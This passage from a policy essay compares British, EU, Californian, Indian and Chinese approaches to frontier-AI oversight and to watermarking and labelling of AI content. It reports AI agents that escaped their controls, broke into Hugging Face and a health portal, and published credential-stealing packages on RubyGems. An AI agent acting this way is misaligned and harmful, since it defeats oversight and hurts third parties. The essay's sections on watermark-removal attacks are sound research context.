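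Ministers still cited the institute's work when they had to explain why testing was voluntary. In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive abilities. Narayan replied that most AI should be regulated where people use it, and that the institute's role was to build evidence for government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not say that the institute made a law unnecessary.

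Pressure for a law grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a law. The committee was concerned about discrimination, privacy and redress as well as the most powerful models, and objected that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. More than 70 members of both houses went further and asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that the government said a ban was not the right approach.

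At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan gave a different reason for not legislating. He said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but training is not forbidden. Even a real ban on training in Britain would do little about models that companies train in America and sell to British customers.

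In October Narayan compared the institute to the factory inspectorate that Parliament created in 1833, after earlier laws on child labour had failed because nobody enforced them. His speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), makes a fair case for expertise inside government, and he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while the institute, which has more than a hundred experts by Narayan's count, has no comparable right of entry.

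The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a similar point in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute but listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, compel a company to report an incident or halt a release. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

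Burnham agreed with much of this assessment. On 30 November he told senior MPs that developers should report incidents quickly and that independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, should check how developers manage risks. He also read from a letter in which the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to a transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute as also telling him that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

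But Burnham wants international principles before a British law. He hopes the G20, a group of large economies, will agree on a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, although he conceded that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. His government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days earlier, the government had stressed the role of existing regulators in its reply to the human rights committee.

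This order is defensible because most leading developers are American or Chinese, and a company that disliked a British law could keep its best models out of a fairly small market. However, an international agreement needs the consent of governments that may not want one, while Parliament could act alone to give the institute a right of access. Sunak's government explicitly gave voluntary testing as a reason for waiting. Labour ministers have mostly given other reasons, so the institute's existence probably explains only part of the delay.

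### A limit on release that companies set for themselves

Britain also helped obtain a stronger promise than the one at Bletchley. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted jointly with South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models from posing them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do this.

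Companies imposed this restriction on themselves. A company first describes a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and then tests each new model for it. A model that has the ability needs stronger safeguards, such as filters on its answers and better protection against theft. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company has to hold the model back.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such frameworks before the summit. By 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve companies with frameworks, all of them Seoul signatories. Nine new frameworks in under a year is a real result for a voluntary agreement, although several signatories, including France's Mistral, were not on METR's list after the February 2025 deadline.

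The companies set very different thresholds. OpenAI's, in its framework of April 2025, was whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. Meta's was whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which is much harder to establish because a model that does the same as a rival's product would not qualify. xAI used test scores, aiming for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 harmful requests on restricted subjects. That figure is easy to check, but it doesn't measure whether the filter works on questions outside the test, which a determined attacker will ask.

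A company sets its own threshold, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. It can also revise the framework as a model approaches the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 revision allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions included first judging that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledging the change.

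Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitment, made in 2023, to pause training or release if its precautions fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if it stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests often gave ambiguous results, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. In place of the commitment, it promised regular risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a public plan for improving its safety work.

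The argument about competitors is serious but, like Brad Smith's about facial recognition, it supports a legal minimum for everyone better than no limit at all. The company's policy had been one of the best examples of voluntary restraint by a company, and it lasted less than three years. California's SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because the law lets companies rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons.

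Companies have also been late with the reports that are supposed to accompany new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, while the company described the March release as experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published its safety document in August. A late report may contain good tests, but customers and outside researchers can't examine them until the model is already in use.

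### How the EU rejected self-regulation

The European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021 around particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament proposed adding duties for the developers of foundation models. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected and circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish information about their models and face no penalties at first. They worried that the Parliament's rules would hold back European developers, especially Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

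The Parliament refused, and in December the negotiators settled on two levels of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test and red-team them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

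Part of the self-regulation proposal survived. A developer can show that it complies with the law by following a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies and others, and the Commission approved it in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and prove their compliance in another way.

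The code turns much of the Seoul promise into something a regulator can examine. A signatory must write a safety framework, set an acceptable level of risk in advance, and go ahead with a model only if its risk is below that level. By the time it releases the model, it must normally send a risk report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. It must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company still chooses the acceptable level of risk, but the AI Office can challenge its choice.

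| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | By the institute, if the company agrees | By the developer, as a legal duty |
| Government access to a model | Voluntary | The Commission can demand it to check compliance |
| Reports of serious incidents | Voluntary | Compulsory, with an unclear definition |
| Power to stop a frontier model | None specific to AI | The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw it |
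| Maximum fine | None specific to AI | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2026, a year after the duties themselves.

### When a rival has already released something dangerous

The AI Office and the companies that signed the code discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in July 2026. Under such a clause, a developer could consider releasing an unsafe model if its competitors had started doing so, on the grounds that one more would add little danger. The AI Office said that companies could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedures, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

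Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1%, and that it rises to 3% when one company releases a dangerous model. A second company's equally dangerous model would then add only 0.2 points, raising the chance to 3.2%, because most attackers can already use the first model. If the second company had released its model first, it would have added 2 points.

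If the first model is available to everyone, holding back the second hurts its developer a lot and protects few people. But this calculation assumes the first model will stay on the market. The Commission can have it withdrawn, which would bring the chance back towards 1%, unless other companies have released their own models in the meantime. A marginal-risk clause therefore makes more sense where nobody can remove the first model, as with an open model. The company relying on the clause would also need good evidence about a competitor's safeguards, which it usually cannot inspect.

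### What the binding duties have added

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best public test of the European rules so far. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, whereas California considered it below the threshold for a report under SB 53. OpenAI's report gave the European regulator information about roughly 1,200 agents that escaped their controls, some 700 of which took part in the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

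It is less clear whether the law required OpenAI to report. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in harmed no one physically, and lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice both add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but neither document is binding. OpenAI had signed the code, however, so the code may have covered an incident that the Act did not.

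The AI Act also applies mainly to models on the European market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal one it did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act. An attack by internal models alone might not have been covered.

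OpenAI did not report at least one other incident, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of software packages for programmers, with hundreds of packages in May 2026. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a break-in at an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI recommends a clearer definition and suggests protecting companies from penalties if they report promptly, as aviation regulators do.

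The European duties have produced at least one useful report, and they let officials act if a company refuses to cooperate. Nobody has yet shown that they reduce harm. The AI Act's testing duty did not prevent the break-in, and nobody has published figures on whether models are safer in Europe than elsewhere, which would be hard to measure because companies mostly sell the same models everywhere. Britain's institute has the better public record of finding and fixing particular flaws. The two approaches could be combined by giving the institute's testers powers like the Commission's, which is close to what the British business committee wants.

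### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

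Sharing alerts could help in cases like RubyGems, where other developers would benefit from an early warning even if no law required a report. But the Paris Call's testing provisions are less demanding than those of the European code, which lists when a company may do without an outside evaluator. The Call also lacks the central promise of the Seoul pledge, that a company will hold back a model it cannot make safe enough. Google and Meta had both signed the Seoul pledge.

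## Watermarks and labels: which restrictions they replaced

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to mark what their systems generate so that software can recognise it as artificial. California, China and India have similar rules, and the companies that signed the 2023 White House pledges promised to mark AI-generated pictures and sound. A fake with a mark or label can stay in circulation, but people can find out where it came from, whereas a ban would prohibit making or sharing it.

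Governments faced the choice between labels and restrictions mainly over election deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made recordings or pictures of candidates doing things they never did. Labels replaced a permit rule in India and heavier duties for developers in Europe. In the United States, they were mostly used where free-speech law made bans hard to defend. China added labels and kept its existing restrictions.

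### What a mark can say about a file

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible token a probability, then uses a random number to choose one. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermark changes only the source of that randomness. A secret key and the few preceding words determine the numbers, so anyone with the key can recompute them later and check whether the text matches them more closely than chance would explain.

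The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a simple version in 2022. Suppose a model is completing "The weather today was cold and" and gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. The key produces a number between 0 and 1 for each word, say 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.9 for "grey". The program raises each number to the power of one divided by the word's probability, which gives 0.31 and 0.77, and picks the word with the higher result, "grey". The key produces different numbers after different preceding words, and over many sentences the program still picks "overcast" 60% of the time.

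But the words it picks tend to have high numbers. The chosen words' numbers average 0.5 in ordinary text and about 0.66 in watermarked text with choices like this one. Over ten such choices, roughly one unmarked text in 25 would score that high by luck, and over 200, practically none would. If only one word is possible, as after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the average stays at 0.5 and the watermark leaves no trace. Short answers, factual passages and computer code therefore carry weaker marks than long essays. Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which uses the same principle but runs a small tournament between candidate words.

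A match means Claude probably had a part in the text. It doesn't identify the user or distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. The lack of a match doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because another company's model would use a different key. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press offices could put an AI signature on their own releases by having Claude clean up, translate or format them. This is true of translations, since Claude chooses every word, but a proofread text keeps nearly all its original words, and Anthropic says the corrections may be too few to produce a match.

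For images, developers typically train two neural networks together. One makes tiny changes to pixels across the whole picture, and the other learns to find the resulting pattern. Between the two steps, engineers crop, compress and recolour the training pictures so that the networks learn patterns that survive such changes. The finished detector returns a score or a short code. A positive result suggests that the picture came from a particular company's system, but not that the picture is misleading. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Watermarking* that most marks can be forged. Someone who collects enough marked pictures can learn to put the mark on any other picture, so a mark is poor evidence that a company's system generated an offensive picture.

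Under the open C2PA standard for signed provenance metadata, the program that makes a picture attaches a list of statements about it, such as the tool, the date and any edits. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file's content changes, and signs both with a private key. Anyone with compatible software can check the signature and recompute the hash. A valid signature and a matching hash show who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but the statements may still be false.

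| | Text watermark | Image watermark | Signed metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the choice of words | In the pixels | In a note attached to the file |
| Who can check it | Holders of the key, or users of the company's detector | Usually the same | Anyone with compatible software |
| What it can record | A few bits at most | A short code | Tool, date, edits and more |
| What a match shows | A company's model probably had a part in the text | The picture probably came from a company's system | A named signer vouched for this exact file |
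| What removes it | Thorough rewriting | Heavy editing or a deliberate attack | A screenshot, or a website that strips metadata |

A missing mark proves nothing with any of these methods. People who intend to deceive can also choose a model that doesn't mark its output. According to Fábrega and colleagues, users can trivially remove every watermark developed so far for open models. Marks are therefore most useful for content from people who aren't trying to hide anything, which often excludes election deepfakes.

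### The Munich accord

In January 2024 automated calls imitating President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. On 16 February, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies signed an agreement on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, but not Midjourney, which makes an image generator.

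The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) committed the companies that signed it to "reasonable precautions" against deceptive AI content about elections. They would work toward attaching machine-readable information to realistic images, audio and video, try to detect deceptive material on their platforms, and explain their policies to the public. The steps applied only through 2024 and excluded models intended for research or mainly for business customers. The companies conceded that no combination of watermarks, metadata and detectors could fully mitigate the risk.

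O'Brien and Swenson (2024) reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* that the signatories did not commit to banning or removing deepfakes. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) pointed out that the accord largely described work already under way. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the companies did not want to impose a "straitjacket" on one another, since each had its own content policies.

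Senator Amy Klobuchar led one bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates and another to require disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI. The Senate's rules committee approved both in May 2024, three months after the accord, but neither became law. If labels had displaced the ban, the disclaimer bill should have done better. Free-speech objections from opponents such as Mitch McConnell are a more likely explanation for the bills' failure than the accord, which was voluntary and contained few commitments.

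A week before the Munich meeting, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that an existing law restricting automated calls covered AI-generated voices, so calls like those in New Hampshire were illegal. That law doesn't apply to the same recording on social media or in a campaign advertisement.

### Election deepfakes in the states

Texas in 2019 and Minnesota in 2023 made it a crime to distribute certain deepfakes before an election. Most other states that passed laws on these deepfakes required a disclosure instead. In 2024, Louisiana's governor vetoed even a disclosure bill, citing the First Amendment and the need for more study of the technology.

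California tried both restrictions and labels. In September 2024 Newsom signed AB 2839, which barred people from maliciously distributing materially deceptive election content around the time of a vote and allowed any recipient to sue. He also signed AB 2655. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025), it would have made large platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. It would also have made them label some other content. A third law, AB 2355, only required political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements.

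Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video with an imitation of her voice, challenged the first two laws, and X and others joined the litigation. Judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. The order therefore blocked the platform law's labelling duty as well as its removal duty.

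Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) quotes Judge Mendez's finding in *Kohls v. Bonta* (29 August 2025) that AB 2839 discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker and targeted protected speech. California had argued earlier in the case that the law restricted only knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm and had a safe harbour for parody and satire. To use the safe harbour, a satirist had to add a disclaimer. Mendez had already found in October 2024 that a disclaimer of the required size would fill the whole screen in a video like Kohls's, and a label that large restricts speech almost as much as a ban does.

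California's legislature passed a broad ban on political deepfakes together with labeling rules, including AB 2355, a more modest disclosure law for committees. The ban did not survive in court, but neither ruling concerned AB 2355. The ban therefore ended because of the court, not because labels replaced it.

American governments can still prohibit some narrower kinds of deception. In 2018 the Supreme Court indicated that states may forbid messages meant to mislead voters about how and when to vote. That would cover a fake video of an election official announcing the wrong polling day, but not one of a candidate insulting farmers. Fraud and non-consensual sexual images are also easier to prohibit than false statements about politicians. If legislators required only a label on a deepfake about polling day, they would give up a restriction they could probably defend in court.

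### California's watermarking bills

AB 3211, introduced in 2024 by Assembly member Buffy Wicks, covered AI-generated content in general. It would have required developers to put provenance data in that content and large platforms to show the data to users. OpenAI supported it in August 2024, the same month it opposed SB 1047, the bill to forbid the release of dangerous models. AB 3211 was not a substitute for SB 1047, though OpenAI's positions make it look like one. The bills addressed different harms, and a watermark on a picture would not prevent a cyberattack on a power grid. The legislature did the reverse of what OpenAI wanted, passing SB 1047 and letting AB 3211 die without a final Senate vote.

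When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, his office's announcement mentioned that he had recently signed AI laws on watermarking and other subjects. Mentioning these laws may have made the veto easier to present, but his veto message gave other reasons for it.

The watermarking law he had signed was SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, which applies to developers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must identify the company and the system, give the time of creation, and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". The penalty is $5,000 per violation.

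These requirements conflict. Signed metadata can hold all the information but is easy to remove. A watermark is harder to remove but holds much less, though it could carry a short code that points to a fuller record elsewhere. Fábrega and colleagues also warn that recording when someone made a picture, and with what tool, can threaten their privacy.

The act should have started in January 2026, but a 2025 law postponed it to 2 August 2026. That law also required large platforms to show users the provenance data in uploaded files from 2027. The legislators delayed a safeguard rather than a restriction, and no ban on undisclosed AI images was set to take its place. The new date matched the European one. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* noted that transparency rules took effect in both places in the same week.

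### How Europe settled on marking

The European case is the best documented. In 2022 the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the AI Act proposed adding two kinds of system to the Act's high-risk list: those that write complex text, such as news articles or novels, that people would mistake for human work, and those that make deepfakes of real people. Developers may sell a high-risk system but must first assess and document it and provide for human oversight. The two members wanted these duties in addition to labels because they thought such content especially likely to deceive.

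*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article based on European Commission documents, reported that OpenAI sent EU officials a paper that September asking them to drop the amendment, saying it might "inadvertently" make GPT-3 and its image generator Dall-E 2 high-risk. The company argued that another part of the act, which required developers to label AI-generated content, would be sufficient. The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said, "They got what they asked for."

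OpenAI named a safeguard and the heavier rule it should replace, and it got the result it wanted. This is strong evidence that the safeguard displaced the rule, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the change, since Microsoft and Google had also lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose systems. Labels were only part of what replaced the amendment, because Parliament also created separate duties for foundation models, including risk assessments.

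Article 50 of the final act requires developers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it. The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt. People and companies that use AI must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the duty for text does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-drafted article without a label if an editor has checked it, even though the developer of the drafting software had to ensure the text was watermarked.

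The European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026) announced the final version of a voluntary code on 10 June 2026. For companies that sign, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. By 18 November it had 266 signatories, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Anthropic. Midjourney and xAI, which make widely used image generators, were not on the list, but the law still applies to them.

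The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The Commission had first proposed a deadline of February 2027 for those systems. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the act's rules on general-purpose models, with lower limits for smaller firms. EU legislators did not consider a mark enough for sexual images made of people without their consent, and a ban on AI systems for making such images also came into force on 2 December.

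The marking duty has changed what companies do. OpenAI had developed a text watermark years earlier but decided not to use it. Its stated reasons included false alarms, stigma for non-native speakers who rely on ChatGPT, and how easily users could remove the mark. Fábrega and colleagues also mention a survey in which 30% of ChatGPT users said they would leave if the company watermarked its text. A rule that also binds OpenAI's competitors largely removes the risk of losing users to them.

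Anthropic says it adopted its text watermark to comply with the act, and that it applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. People in countries with no such law therefore get marked output too. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking the output of every Claude model launched in the EU from 2 August.

Some critics complained that watermarking must make a model's writing worse because it interferes with the choice of words. According to Uuk's summary in August, Kalina Bontcheva, a professor who helped lead the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. She said the drafters had discussed a threshold with the main providers and set it at 200 tokens, about 150 words. Google DeepMind had earlier watermarked part of the live traffic of its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically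 significant difference in users' ratings. The threshold is sensible, but it leaves out many social-media posts, and texts that short can still be effective propaganda.

### Laws that ask for what the technology can't do

Fábrega and colleagues examined how well policymakers understand these tools. They collected 49 American and EU documents published between January 2022 and January 2025, and two of the researchers sorted the contents by theme. Forty-three of the documents were bills or laws, and the other six included official guidance and an executive order. Only seven of the 43 had become law, including SB 942 and the AI Act. Most of the others lapsed when a legislative session ended.

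Twenty-six of the 43 required disclosure from people who use AI, usually for a particular purpose such as political advertising. Fourteen required it from developers, and all of these called for marks on a system's output in terms too broad to follow literally. If someone asks a chatbot for a single vowel or the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick*, the answer has no room for a watermark. Seventeen covered any content made with AI at all, which could include a photograph that a phone had automatically brightened.

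Only two of the bills that required hidden marks, AB 3211 and SB 942, described a way to detect them. Under the others, a developer could in theory comply by using a mark that nobody can read. Counting the AI Act among the others is slightly unfair because it does require output to be detectable, but it doesn't specify by whom or with what tool.

Ten documents called for marks that are hard to remove, without specifying which changes a mark should survive. One image watermark may survive cropping but not compression, while another may survive compression but not cropping, so a developer can't tell from these documents which to choose. A Pennsylvania bill was much more specific, requiring a mark that covered 30% of a picture and was at least half opaque. Seven bills would have banned removing marks. Read literally, most could have made it illegal to compress a picture or to test how easily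 a watermark comes off.

Courts would probably not read the vaguest provisions so literally, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The study also ends before the EU code, which settled at least the question of short texts. It did not examine whether legislators had chosen labels over a ban, so it can't show how often labels replaced restrictions. Its findings are more relevant to deciding later whether a company's marks are good enough.

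In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) argue that vague rules encourage "symbolic compliance". A company gets credit for announcing a watermark, but a strong one that outsiders can test costs money and may drive away users. They recommend standard tests, independent auditors and a public register of results.

### India's two-week permit rule

On 1 March 2024, shortly before a general election, India's technology ministry told platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "untested" or unreliable AI models to the public. A week earlier, a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law over its Gemini chatbot's answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The notice also told companies to warn users about errors and to label content that could be used as misinformation or a deepfake.

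Startups protested that the permit rule could put them out of business and favour large companies that could afford to comply, according to *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024). Foreign technology firms objected too. The minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then said on X that the rule applied only to large platforms, a limit the notice had not specified. On 15 March the ministry withdrew the permit requirement. Outlook Business' *Govt Removes Permit Requirement For Untested AI Models; Calls For Labelling Content* (2024) reported that companies would instead have to label AI-generated content and warn users that a model might be unreliable.

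India dropped its permit rule within two weeks and relied on labels instead, but the labels probably didn't cause the change. They were already in the first notice, and the pressure came from companies that found the rule unworkable. The labels did let the ministry drop the rule without leaving the subject unregulated. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* (2024) points out that such notices aren't binding under Indian law and that the first one didn't define "untested", so the restriction was weaker than it sounded. The labels also addressed only some of the original concerns. A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes may help a careful user, but it won't stop someone who wants to spread a deepfake.

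Since February 2026, India has required platforms that help people make or share realistic synthetic content to label it prominently and, where technically feasible, attach permanent metadata. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. The government dropped a draft requirement that labels cover at least 10% of a picture. This time India also tightened a restriction in the same rules, cutting the time platforms have to obey an official or court order to remove illegal content from 36 hours to three.

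### China added labels and kept its controls

China required labels in addition to other restrictions, not in exchange for loosening them. Rules in force since January 2023 require labels on deepfakes that might confuse the public and prohibit using the technology to make fake news. Since August 2023, companies offering public chatbots that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment, register with the authorities, and keep their systems from generating content that the state forbids. The internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

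In September 2025 the government added more detailed labelling rules. Developers must put visible or audible labels on content that could confuse the public, and metadata in the files. Platforms must check uploaded files for that metadata and, if they find it, label the post as AI-generated. If they don't find it but the user declares that AI made the content, they label the post as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but they detect signs of AI, they label the post as suspected AI-generated. Users can ask a developer for a copy without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the developer must keep a record for at least six months.

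China's labeling rules address several of the gaps that Fábrega and colleagues found in American bills, because they specify who must look for a mark and what to do when it is missing. The government did not relax its registration requirements or content rules in return. China's example shows that labels don't have to replace restrictions, though its government was not trying to protect political speech, the concern that limited California.

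It also makes the labels hard to evaluate. If deceptive videos became rarer in China, the cause could be the labels, the registration of developers, the censors or users' fear of punishment. Nemecek and colleagues describe enforcement as uneven even under China's earlier, more directive rules. And a correct label doesn't make a video legal. Kohls could defend his parody of Harris in court and win, but a Chinese platform would have to remove a similar parody of the country's leader, even if it was clearly labelled.

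## How well watermarks and labels have worked

Suppose someone makes a fake picture of a flooded city with an AI image generator and posts it on Instagram. A viewer will learn that it is fake only if the generator marked the file, the mark survived editing and uploading, Instagram looked for the mark and displayed a label, and the viewer noticed the label and believed it. Even if each of these four steps worked 80% of the time, only about 41 of every 100 viewers would find out. In tests, several of the steps have worked much less than 80% of the time.

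### Generators that add no mark

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators. They asked each for at least two pictures, one of a PhD student and one an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the services' documentation and any published code for mention of a mark, and ran the pictures through software that reads metadata and the few watermarks that have a public detector.

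Nineteen of the 50 generators, or 38%, used some mark that software can read. Twelve used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark (Google's Gemini used both). The paper counts all 19 as adequate, which is generous, because five marked only some of their pictures. The true number of generators using marks could be somewhat higher, since a service may use a watermark that it never mentions and that outsiders can't detect.

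Large companies were far more likely than small ones to mark their pictures. Eight of the ten services that ran their own models did so, compared with 11 of the other 40, which mostly built on somebody else's model. This helps explain why the companies that signed the White House pledges scored 92% for having a marking system while most popular generators had none. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use an open-source watermarking tool with some of their models, but many services built on those models produced pictures without the watermark, so someone who wants an unmarked fake can use one of those services instead of removing a watermark.

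Visible labels were rarer. Nine services put one in the picture, but five of those let users remove it by ticking a box or paying. The other four, or 8% of the total, always labelled deepfakes by labelling every picture they made. Some of the large services refused to draw Trump at all, which prevents fakes of him more reliably than a label would.

The European marking duty had not yet begun, so these results are a baseline and don't show who broke the law. They do suggest that enforcement will be hard, because outside Hugging Face, which hosts models from many developers, only three of the 40 services had a provider based in the EU.

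### Marks that get lost on the way

In October 2025, journalists made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file contained signed metadata describing it as AI-generated. They then posted it on eight social platforms with the default settings and reported the results in The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). All eight platforms removed the metadata. Only YouTube labelled the video, and viewers had to open its description to read that it contained "altered or synthetic content". A test of one video can't establish a failure rate, but the same result on all eight platforms is unlikely to be due to chance.

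Platforms have long removed metadata because it takes up bandwidth and can reveal private details, such as where someone took a photograph. A platform can also read the metadata and label a video before discarding the metadata, but people who see the video after someone downloads it and posts it elsewhere will not have that information.

A watermark in an image's pixels should remain when the metadata is gone. Reuters tested this in July 2026 with 40 pictures from Muse Image, Meta's image generator, according to OODA Loop's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*. Meta's public detector recognised all 40 originals. After the journalists cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their original size, it missed 22 of them (55%). Meta had said on its website that the detector could identify cropped pictures. The company told Reuters that the tool was a preview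 and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

The result doesn't apply to every watermark. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who had not evaluated Meta's tool, said in University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (2026) that how much cropping, resizing or compression weakens a watermark depends on its design. Google's SynthID, the most widely adopted image watermark, can also go undetected. Staff at the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, found that Google's detector missed an AI-generated picture when they photographed it on a screen.

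People who set out to remove watermarks often succeed. In a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the winning team erased about 95% of the watermarks in the test pictures with little visible damage. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tried an attack on seven watermarking methods, and no method had more than 43% of its watermarks still detectable afterward. Skilled researchers carried out these attacks, but forgers without those skills could use them if someone turned them into a program. The EBU reports that internet users have already built tools that they claim remove SynthID.

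### Platforms that don't look

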